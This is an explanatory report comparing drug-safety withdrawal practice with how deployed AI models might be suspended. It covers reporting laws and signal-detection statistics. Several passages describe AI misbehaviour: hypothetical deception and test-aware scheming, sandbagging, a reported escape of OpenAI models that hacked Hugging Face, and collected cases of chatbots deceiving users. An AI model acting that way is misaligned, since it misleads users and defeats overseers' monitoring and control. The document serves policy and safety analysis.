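# Evidence Thresholds for Withdrawing a Deployed AI Model After Dangerous Behavior: What Drug Safety Regulation Offers

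## The decision to pull a drug or an AI model

Drug regulators are government agencies that decide which medicines companies may sell. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this in the United States, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) shares the job with national agencies in the European Union. Sometimes an approved medicine turns out to injure people even though it passed every required test. The regulator then has to choose between adding a warning, limiting who may take the medicine, and ending its sale.

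AI developers and the governments that oversee them face a very similar decision when a model passes its tests and goes into use, and someone then catches it doing something dangerous, such as misleading the people who rely on it. They must decide whether the developer should shut it off and how much evidence that should require. Drug regulators have made this kind of decision for decades and have a routine for it, but AI developers have far less practice.

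### One drug, from approval to withdrawal

Suppose a company tests a new painkiller on 3,000 people, sees no serious reactions and wins approval. Nobody yet knows that the drug causes liver failure in about 1 of every 10,000 people who take it. Half a million people take it in the first year, so about fifty of them develop liver failure. Five steps lead from these cases to the drug's removal. They simplify the European system that the European Medicines Agency's *From laboratory to patients* (2025) describes for the general public.

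1. Reports arrive. A doctor treats a patient for liver failure, notices that the patient began taking the painkiller a month earlier, and tells the national agency. The doctor does not have to prove that the drug was to blame. Patients can send such reports too, and companies must pass on the ones they receive. Specialists call them spontaneous reports. Perhaps a dozen of the fifty cases ever reach the regulator.
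2. Someone finds a signal. Agency staff screen the database for side effects that turn up with one drug more often than they would expect, and liver failure stands out for the painkiller. A signal is a reason to investigate. It does not yet establish that the drug does harm.
3. Assessors judge causality. Some of the patients drank heavily, or took other medicines that damage the liver. The assessors ask whether patients recovered after they stopped taking the painkiller, whether the trouble came back in anyone who restarted it, whether higher doses made it worse, and whether the drug's chemistry could explain it.
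4. The regulator weighs benefit against risk. Patients with a life-threatening cancer might reasonably accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of liver failure. People with a sore back, who can buy other painkillers, probably would not.
5. The regulator chooses an action. The mildest is to keep watching. Beyond that it can order a new study, add a warning to the leaflet, restrict the drug's use, suspend it while more information comes in, or cancel its authorization, and the law sets tests for the heavier measures. Suppose that it first limits the painkiller to short courses, that liver failures continue, and that it then ends the sale for good.

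Few safety signals lead to a drug's withdrawal. In 2024 the European Medicines Agency assessed 1,254 potential signals involving 990 medicines, and 32 signals led to a change in a medicine's product information. The FDA likewise uses reports to update labels and only "on rare occasions" to reconsider an approval, according to its *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs*.

### Why approval trials miss rare harms

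The painkiller's maker did nothing wrong in its trial, but the trial was too small to show the problem. If a harm strikes each person independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* people in a trial escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a harm that strikes 1 person in 1,000, the chance that no case will appear in a trial of 3,000 people is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. In a trial like the painkiller's, with 3,000 people and a harm that strikes 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%.

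*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) recommends a statistical shortcut called the "rule of three" to people who assess drug safety. If none of *n* people suffers the harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate much above 1 in 1,000, but not lower rates. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a 1-in-10,000 harm, a company would need about 30,000 participants.

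Hardly any company recruits that many. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, looked at 498 new medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023 and counted the people who had taken each one before approval. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. The chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm entirely is about 17% with 1,787 people and about 72% with 333. The median across all the medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 and has mostly stayed below 900 since 2017. An international guideline from 1994 calls for at least 1,000 people for drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life, but Bouwman and colleagues point out that it gives no reason for that number.

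All this overstates what trials can detect, because a case can occur without anyone recognizing that the drug caused it. One liver failure among 3,000 volunteers could be bad luck. Trials also tend to leave out people who have other illnesses or take other medicines, and those people will use the drug once it is on sale, often for longer than any volunteer did.

The same arithmetic applies to software. A chatbot that behaves well in 3,000 independent test conversations may still misbehave in 1 of every 1,000. A developer can run another 27,000 conversations far more cheaply than a drug company can recruit another 27,000 patients, but the extra conversations help only if they resemble what users will do.

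### The proposal for an "FDA for AI"

The idea of regulating software like medicine is about a decade old, and Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) was an early full version of it. Tutt, a US government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, wanted to bar companies from selling certain complex algorithms until a federal agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use. Tutt argued that software that learns from data fails in ways its makers cannot foresee or explain. One example was IBM's Watson, which answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities while beating two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Its engineers did not really know why, and had no ready way to teach it not to repeat the mistake.

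The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects several statements by others on this theme. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable systems and be able to revoke those licenses. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took no position on whether AI needs such an agency, but it identified two things worth borrowing from the FDA. A regulator that controls entry to the market has the most leverage before a sale, when the company badly wants approval. The FDA's demand for evidence also forced drug companies to find out how their own products work.

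In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said that new models should be released only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Later that month, Trump postponed signing the planned White House order (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). An order did follow, and in July the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that it might have created an FDA for AI in practice, with standards that outsiders could not determine. By October, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, was also calling for FDA-style approval (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

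Scholars of regulation have been more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell define "approval regulation" as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and receives a license that depends on them. They think simply copying this system would work poorly for the most advanced AI. They expect trouble defining the product at all, judging harms whose probability nobody can estimate, and dealing with risks that may spread.

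Nearly all of these proposals are about permission before sale. But the painkiller's harm became known after sales began, and the AI Now Institute found that the FDA's power is weaker at that stage. Whether the methods regulators use after approval can help with AI depends in part on whether a model can be taken off the market, which drug regulators can mostly take for granted with their products.

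### What pulling a model involves

An AI model is a computer program that learned its behavior from data. What it learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model is deployed once people other than its testers can use it, whether they are the public, a few selected customers or only the company's own staff.

Developers deploy models in two main ways. Some keep the weights and run the model on computers they own or rent, where it receives users' questions and sends back answers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". The same four actions mean quite different things in the two cases.

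| Action | Served model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal: ending all access, with no set date for return | The developer switches the model off for everyone | The developer can remove its own download page; existing copies keep working |
| Suspension: ending access for a time, to gather evidence or repair a fault | The developer switches the model off, and later on again | Nothing comparable exists for copies already downloaded |
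| Restriction: limiting who may use it, for what, or under which safeguards | The developer blocks certain users or requests, or adds filters | A license can forbid some uses, but users can ignore it and remove the safeguards |
| Rollback: going back to an earlier version | The developer sends all requests to the older model | Each person with a copy decides whether to go back |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was suspended in June 2026, was a served model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of such a model can do: monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host has none of these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded. The copy runs on its holder's machine without contacting the developer, who may not know that it exists. The holder can retrain it, remove its safety features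 and pass it on.

Released model weights are harder to withdraw than pills. When a factory stops making a drug, the remaining stock runs out or expires, but weights don't expire and anyone can easily copy them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Released weights are also harder to correct. The host of a served model can repair it for all users at once, whereas a corrected set of weights helps only those who install it.

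Developers have good reasons to publish weights anyway. Hospitals and companies can run an open-weight model on their own premises without sending data elsewhere, and outside researchers can inspect it in ways a served model does not allow. Open-weight models can also be capable. OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025 and found it only 1.2 percentage points behind the company's best closed model on one measure of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites this result as a sign of how far the gap had narrowed. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set more cautious limits for open-weight models before release, since they cannot count on fixing problems later.

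### Deception and scheming

Of the behaviors that might lead a developer to pull a model, deception is the hardest to handle the way a drug regulator handles a side effect. Deception here means model behavior that leads someone to a false belief. For example, a traveler asks a chatbot to check whether a train runs on Sundays. The chatbot replies that it has checked and that the train runs, but it never consulted the timetable, and the traveler waits for a train that never comes. This definition leaves open whether the model intended to mislead. It may have said it checked simply because helpful assistants tend to write such sentences.

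A model schemes when it uses deception to pursue an aim that it hides from its developers or users. Suppose a shopping assistant acquired a lasting preference for one retailer during training. It steers customers there and invents price comparisons to justify the choice, but gives honest advice whenever a conversation looks like a test.

The timetable chatbot's developer can hope to measure and repair its fault, but the shopping assistant's fault also makes the measurement unreliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a related behavior, "sandbagging", as performing below one's real ability on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. A pill cannot respond to being tested, so the painkiller damages livers at the same rate whether or not anyone is running a trial.

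### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides whether to pull a drug or an AI model can make two mistakes. One is to pull a safe product, so that patients lose a treatment that worked or businesses lose a model they built their services on. The other is to keep a dangerous product in use, so that the injuries continue. More evidence makes both mistakes less likely, but gathering it takes time, and meanwhile the product stays in use unless someone suspends it.

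An evidence threshold is the point at which keeping a product has a greater expected loss than withdrawing it. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the product does more harm than good. Let *K* be the loss from keeping it if it does, and *W* the loss from withdrawing it if it does not. The threshold is passed when *p* × *K* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *K*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If keeping a dangerous product would be nine times as bad as withdrawing a safe one, the threshold is 10%, and waiting for proof would be a mistake.

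The threshold therefore depends on the alternatives. It is low for the painkiller, because patients can switch to another one, and much higher for the only drug that works against a fatal cancer. A served model with a decent older version available is more like the painkiller, at least for users who can manage with the older version. Suspension further reduces the harm from a mistake, because the developer can reverse it. Scheming, however, makes *p* hard to estimate, since good test results may mean only that the model recognized the test. For downloadable weights, the developer has to make the whole comparison before release, when there are no reports from ordinary use yet.

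## How reports of harm are collected

Regulators usually learn that a drug on the market is harming people when someone reports it. Many countries set up national reporting systems in the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Today detailed rules cover who must report, what a report must contain and how soon it is due. Comparable rules for AI models are only a year or two old.

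### From a patient to a database

Suppose a hospital doctor in Ohio suspects that the painkiller from the earlier example caused a patient's liver failure. American law lets the doctor tell the FDA, tell the manufacturer or do nothing. The patient has the same choice, but the manufacturer must pass the reports it receives on to the FDA. Health workers who report voluntarily get some protection from lawsuits, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025). The EU system is similar, although some member countries also require doctors to report.

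A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an event. An age or a set of initials is enough to make the patient identifiable. But "several people got sick on this drug" is not a valid report, because nobody could follow it up or check whether the same cases had already been reported.

How fast the manufacturer must report a reaction depends on whether it is serious and whether it is unexpected. A reaction is serious if it kills, threatens life, puts someone in the hospital, disables them, causes a birth defect or is of similar medical importance. It is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it. In the United States, a company has 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Other reactions go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and then yearly. In the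 EU, the 15 days apply to every serious reaction, expected or not, and companies have 90 days to report non-serious ones. The company must report even if it does not agree that its drug was to blame.

Someone then has to translate the reporter's words into standard terms. One doctor may write "liver shut down" and another "hepatic failure", and a computer would count these as two different events. The FDA codes events with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which groups tens of thousands of specific terms under broader ones. Coding involves judgment, so one coder may file a case under liver failure while another files a similar case under jaundice. A search for liver failure would then find only the first.

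The same case can also arrive more than once. The doctor tells the manufacturer, the patient tells the FDA, and the maker of another drug the patient was taking sends a third report. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the World Health Organization's database, looks for such duplicates by scoring pairs of reports. For each field *i*, such as sex or date of birth, the program compares how likely the two entries *a* and *b* would be if the reports described the same case and if they described unrelated cases:

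score = Σ log₂ [ P(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ* | same case) / P(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ* | unrelated cases) ]

Suppose two reports both describe a woman. Two reports of the same case would match on this, but an unrelated second patient would also be a woman about half the time. The match is therefore only twice as likely for a true duplicate, and each doubling adds 1 point to the pair's score. Perhaps 1 in 25,000 unrelated pairs would share a date of birth, so that match adds more than 14 points. The real method also allows for typing errors. Staff review the pairs with the highest scores.

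The largest databases are the FDA's, the European Medicines Agency's EudraVigilance, and the World Health Organization's VigiBase, which pools tens of millions of reports from more than 150 countries. The FDA's database was called the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) until March 11, 2026, when the agency moved its data to the new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). According to PharmTech (2026), AEMS replaces seven databases, and the FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter. The move did not change what companies have to submit, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). Most research on American reports still uses the old name.

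### Missing reports and sudden floods

Most side effects are never reported to these databases. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reports with a fuller count of reactions, taken for example from hospital records. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The median was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

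If 85% of the painkiller's fifty liver failures went unreported, the regulator would hear of seven or eight, fewer than the dozen assumed earlier. The regulator also cannot estimate the true number by multiplying the reports by a standard factor, because the share of cases that go unreported varies too much. In the middle half of Hazell and Shakir's studies, it ranged from 82% to 98%. For fifty cases, that would mean between nine reports and one.

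A 2023 review by García-Abeijon and colleagues found that health workers often believed only severe reactions needed reporting, or put off reporting for lack of time or interest. Familiar and mild side effects probably go unreported the most for these reasons, but a doctor may also fail to recognize a new and serious one.

Publicity can instead raise the number of reports. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients and appearance but kept the active ingredient the same. New Zealand's monitoring center had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years, and it received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, according to a 2009 account by Faasse, Cundy and Petrie. In later work, Faasse and colleagues found that reports of the symptoms mentioned on television increased after the coverage. Some patients may have had real trouble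 with the new tablets, but a roughly 2,000-fold rise in the reporting rate is very hard to explain that way.

The number of reports depends on how many people use the drug, how often it harms them, and how likely they and their doctors are to report the harm. Regulators have statistical methods for dealing with this, but those methods rely on a regular supply of reports in a common format. No government yet has a similar supply of reports about AI models.

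### What AI developers must report

California and the EU require some AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 1, 2027. The table includes the American drug rule for comparison.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug rule | A serious reaction that the label does not list | 15 days | FDA | In force |
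| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident", defined as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

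SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorization, and death or injury results;
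- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident would contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to do one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

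The deception category is the only one that does not require anyone to have been harmed. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The behavior must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Most deception therefore falls outside the law. The chatbot that pretended to check a train timetable does not count, because it misled a traveler rather than its developer. The shopping assistant that behaves honestly whenever it seems to be under test does defeat its developer's checks, but the developer would not have to report it, because steering customers to one retailer is not a catastrophic risk. If the developer had caught the assistant in a test built to expose such behavior, the exclusion for evaluations would also apply. The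 exclusion is sensible because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior to study it, and a duty to report every success would discourage them from looking, but it also means the state may not hear about some of the clearest evidence of scheming.

SB 53's limit of 10²⁶ operations leaves out further cases because it doesn't count the computing used to run a model, though it does count later fine-tuning. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys research on how developers can get more from a model without training it longer, for instance by letting it work longer on each answer.

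A California report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The state's emergency office (Cal OES) has an online portal for this, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but is not required to review those from the public.

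New York's law uses the same definition, as does a similar Illinois law, SB 315, according to LawAI, a legal research group. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the rules. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must register with the state by January 1, through a portal that opened on November 10. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

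Reports in both states are exempt from public records laws. From January 2027, California's office must send the legislature and the governor a public yearly summary that combines incidents from all developers and removes the names. Outsiders will not be able to tell from it which model is causing problems, whereas they can search the FDA's database for one drug and one side effect. Other states may not see the original reports either. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

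The EU's AI Act counts an event as a serious incident if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is broader than California's list in that a single serious injury is enough, without any need to show that a catastrophe was possible. But it has no category for a model that deceives its developer and is caught before it does any harm. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines: 2 days for damage to critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious security breaches (including cases in which a model copies out its own weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for most other harms. Providers of AI systems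 for high-risk uses such as hiring follow separate rules and report to national authorities.

### A hack that may not have been reportable

The first big case for the American definition came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing some models internally when they escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and tools. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

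California's emergency office concluded that this incident did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A spokesperson told Mission Local, which published the article, that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. LawAI thinks it is "far from clear" whether this one was. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual physical harm or a catastrophe, and a stolen password or a copied database is neither. The fourth covers deception, but lawyers could dispute whether a model that breaks out of a test environment has deceived its developer, and whether the test was designed to elicit that behavior.

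The public learned about the hack anyway, because both companies disclosed it. OpenAI also let in outside investigators, but they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). A subpoena can obtain facts that a company would rather not disclose, but the state has to know enough to ask for them.

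OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to widen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes a request for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could" get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, wording that would include near misses. In November, a state report also recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the legislature has not yet acted on it.

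### Proposals for a fuller system

Before the hack, Gailmard and colleagues had compared 11 American reporting systems, mostly for drugs, vaccines, aviation and computer security, and proposed a broader system for AI with two tiers. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches or malicious behavior that nobody had planned for. Users and businesses that build on a model could voluntarily report anything less serious.

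Gailmard and colleagues argue for keeping the compulsory list short because a vague or very broad duty floods the agency with trivial reports, so that serious ones get lost, and can lead companies to comply in form only. The list could grow as the agency gained experience. A short list written in advance will still miss harms its drafters did not foresee, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The voluntary tier is supposed to catch such cases, but Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting, and judging by the drug figures, the problem could be severe.

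Legal protection may encourage companies to report near misses. Pilots who report one to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System get some immunity from penalties, including suspension of their flying certificates. NASA makes only anonymized versions of the reports public. An AI company has similar reasons to keep quiet about a model that almost caused serious harm. But a fault in a model can recur across millions of conversations, so immunity for the company would be a bigger concession than immunity for one pilot.

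Gailmard and colleagues would also send reports through existing agencies where possible. If an AI tool in a medical device failed, for example, the report would go to the FDA. This would save money and put each case before people who understand the setting. But one faulty model could produce a few odd reports at each of several agencies, too few to worry any one of them. The proposal therefore includes cross-referencing between agencies, which would require a shared record of the model and version involved.

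*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a shorter Stanford HAI brief by three of the same researchers, compares AI with social media. Nobody required social media companies to track harms systematically, so policymakers noticed problems such as damage to users' mental health only once they had become crises. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more positive about SB 53 because the law gives the government some evidence without fixing detailed rules too early. The report still argues that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

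### Cases from public posts

Researchers outside the companies have also collected cases. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, accepts voluntary reports of harm from all kinds of AI systems and lets anyone read them. It offers no formal legal protection to people who submit reports.

In work published in March 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for scheming in posts on the social network X where people shared what chatbots and AI agents had done. Its researchers picked out posts that appeared to show a model deceiving its user or working around instructions. They found nearly 700 cases over about six months, and the monthly number rose roughly fivefold in that time.

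These posts resemble spontaneous reports about drugs. They come from ordinary use, so they can reveal behavior that no tester thought to look for, and researchers can collect them without a company's permission. But people post what is surprising or funny, and they can post only what they noticed, so a successful deception would go unreported. The rise might mean that models schemed more often, but it might also mean that more people were using AI agents, or that earlier posts had taught them what to look for, much as television did in New Zealand. Screenshots are also easy to fake, and they may leave out the instructions that led to the model's behavior.

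### What developers' logs add

The developer of a served model can have much better evidence than any of this, because the conversations pass through its own computers. If the traveler complains about the chatbot that claimed to have checked the timetable, the developer can look up the exact conversation, see which version of the model answered, and check whether it opened the timetable. It can then search for other conversations in which the model falsely claimed to have looked something up, including those in which the user never noticed. It also knows the total number of conversations. A drug regulator reading a doctor's report usually has none of this information, and has to use sales or prescriptions to estimate how many people took the drug.

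Logs provide less evidence of what happened after the chatbot answered. They show that it gave a false answer, but not that the traveler waited for a train that never came. In a drug report, by contrast, the harm is clear but its cause is in doubt. A good reporting system for AI would need both the log and the user's account.

The logs also have gaps, because some business customers do not allow the developer to store their conversations, and copies of an open-weight model send no data back to the developer. Reading stored conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, and Ansari points out that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Ansari examined 20 technical methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and found that 15 rely on tools already in commercial use. But this readiness depends on the cooperation of the company running the model,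 which can defeat many of the methods if it wants to hide something.

Even a cooperative developer may miss dangerous behavior. In October 2026, outside testers reported gaps in one developer's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally. A scheming model would have reason to act where monitoring is weakest, so an absence of alerts is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it would be for an ordinary fault.

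Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's account of what the logs contain. A user sees only their own conversations, and a regulator sees what the company reports. SB 53 requires California's largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The developers write these summaries themselves, and the law does not require them to hand over the logs.

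## Signal statistics in drug safety

EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). That is too many for assessors to study one by one, so software first counts how often each drug is reported with each side effect and flags combinations that look unusual. Assessors then read the reports behind those combinations. The calculations are mostly simple, and regulators have had more than twenty years to learn when they give misleading results.

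### Why reports cannot give a rate

Suppose a small national database holds 500 reports about the painkiller from the earlier example, and 12 of them are of liver failure. The drug's risk cannot be calculated from those 12 reports alone, because it also depends on how many people took the drug. The reported cases would amount to 1 in 1,000 users if 12,000 people took it, but only 1 in a million if 12 million did. Even a good estimate of the number of users would not be enough to calculate the risk, because most cases go unreported.

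Disproportionality gets round this by using the drug's other reports in place of a count of users. In a simple model:

reports of liver failure = users × rate of liver failure × share reported

all reports = users × rate of all reactions × share reported

Analysts divide the painkiller's liver failure reports by all its reports, then compare the result with the same proportion for other drugs. The division cancels the number of users. It also cancels the share of reactions that get reported, though only if doctors report liver failure about as readily as other reactions. They probably report it more readily than headaches, but if they do so for every drug, the comparison with other drugs removes most of that difference.

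In *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to 1992, when Bruno Stricker used reports to study whether the antibiotic cefaclor was linked to serum sickness, an immune reaction.

### The two-by-two table

The calculation needs four counts. Suppose the same database has 100,000 reports about all other drugs, and 600 of those name liver failure.

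| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | *a* = 12 | *b* = 488 | 500 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 600 | *d* = 99,400 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two proportions:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 2.4% / 0.6% = 4

Liver failure therefore makes up four times as large a share of reports for the painkiller as for other drugs, but this does not mean the painkiller makes liver failure four times as likely.

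The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of proportions:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = *ad* / *bc* ≈ 4.07

The two ratios are close here because liver failure is a small part of each row. If half of the painkiller's 500 reports named liver failure, the PRR would be about 83 and the ROR about 166. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression of neuroleptic malignant syndrome*, a study of a dangerous reaction to psychiatric drugs, associates the ROR with the Dutch reporting center and the PRR with the European Medicines Agency. The agency's staff have used both. For example, Candore, Monzon and colleagues used the ROR in *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*.

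A ratio of 4 could still be a coincidence, so analysts add further conditions. Evans and colleagues proposed the best-known set in 2001. A combination counts as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, chi-squared is at least 4 and there are at least 3 cases. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. With *N* as the total number of reports and a standard correction for small counts, it is

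χ² = *N* (|*ad* − *bc*| − *N*/2)² / [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

For a single unrelated pair, the probability of getting a value of 4 or more by chance is below 5%. The painkiller has a value of about 24, a PRR of 4 and 12 cases, so it easily passes all three tests.

Other analysts use a confidence interval, which is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For the ROR, the 95% interval is

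exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)]

which gives 2.3 to 7.3 for the painkiller. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) favors a rule that the bottom of the interval should be above 1, together with a minimum number of reports. When a ratio rests on few reports, its interval is wide and the bottom falls further below the estimate, so the rule already makes weak evidence less likely to count.

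The agency also warns against requiring a higher ratio. Ratios tend to be larger for drugs that raise the risk more, so a stricter cut-off would miss reactions that a drug makes only somewhat more common. Such a drug could still injure many people if millions took it. To reduce false alarms, the agency would rather require more reports.

False alarms are inevitable with this much testing. In 2025, European regulators produced screening reports for 2,799 active substances. If each substance had reports of just ten kinds of event, there would be almost 28,000 drug-event pairs to test. A test with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm would flag about 700 of them even if none of the drugs caused any of the events.

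### Shrinking estimates that rest on few reports

Many combinations in a large database have only one or two reports. To judge them, analysts first work out how many reports they would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated:

*E* = (all reports for the drug × all reports for the event) / all reports in the database

For the painkiller, *E* is 500 × 612 / 100,500, or about 3, against 12 observed reports, so the ratio is about 4. For a rarely used drug and a rare event, the expected count might be 0.05, and a single report would give a ratio of 20. That looks far more alarming than the painkiller's ratio, even though chance could explain a single report.

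Bayesian methods reduce this problem by starting from the assumption that most drugs are unrelated to most events. They pull every estimate toward a ratio of 1, an adjustment called shrinkage, which weakens as reports accumulate.

Andrew Bate and colleagues at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre introduced one such measure, the information component (IC), in 1998. Niklas Norén and colleagues later gave it a simpler form, in which *O* is the observed number of reports:

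IC = log₂ [(*O* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means that the observed count matches the expected one, and each additional point means a doubling. Analysts usually call a combination a signal if the lower end of the IC's 95% interval, written IC₀₂₅, is above 0. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents*, a study of drugs for fungal infections, approximates it as

IC₀₂₅ = IC − 3.3 / √(*O* + 0.5) − 2 / √(*O* + 0.5)³

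The table applies these formulas to one report where analysts expected 0.05, and to 40 reports where they expected 10.

| | 1 report, 0.05 expected | 40 reports, 10 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio, *O* / *E* | 20 | 4 |
| Ratio after shrinkage | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| IC | 1.45 | 1.95 |
| IC₀₂₅ | −2.34 | 1.42 |
| Signal? | No | Yes |

Shrinkage cuts the single report's ratio from 20 to less than 3 but hardly changes the ratio for the 40 reports. The painkiller still counts as a signal, with an IC of 1.82 and a lower bound of 0.84.

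The 0.5 in these formulas is a fixed choice. William DuMouchel's method, published in 1999 and known as the gamma-Poisson shrinker, instead estimates from the database itself how strongly to shrink. It treats the observed count as a random draw whose average is λ*E*, where λ is the true reporting ratio for that combination. Before looking at any one combination, it assumes that the values of λ across the database follow a mixture of two gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers:

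λ ~ *P* × Gamma(α₁, β₁) + (1 − *P*) × Gamma(α₂, β₂)

A mixture can represent many ordinary combinations and a minority with high ratios. The software fits the five constants to all the combinations at once, then updates the distribution of λ for each combination using that combination's own count.

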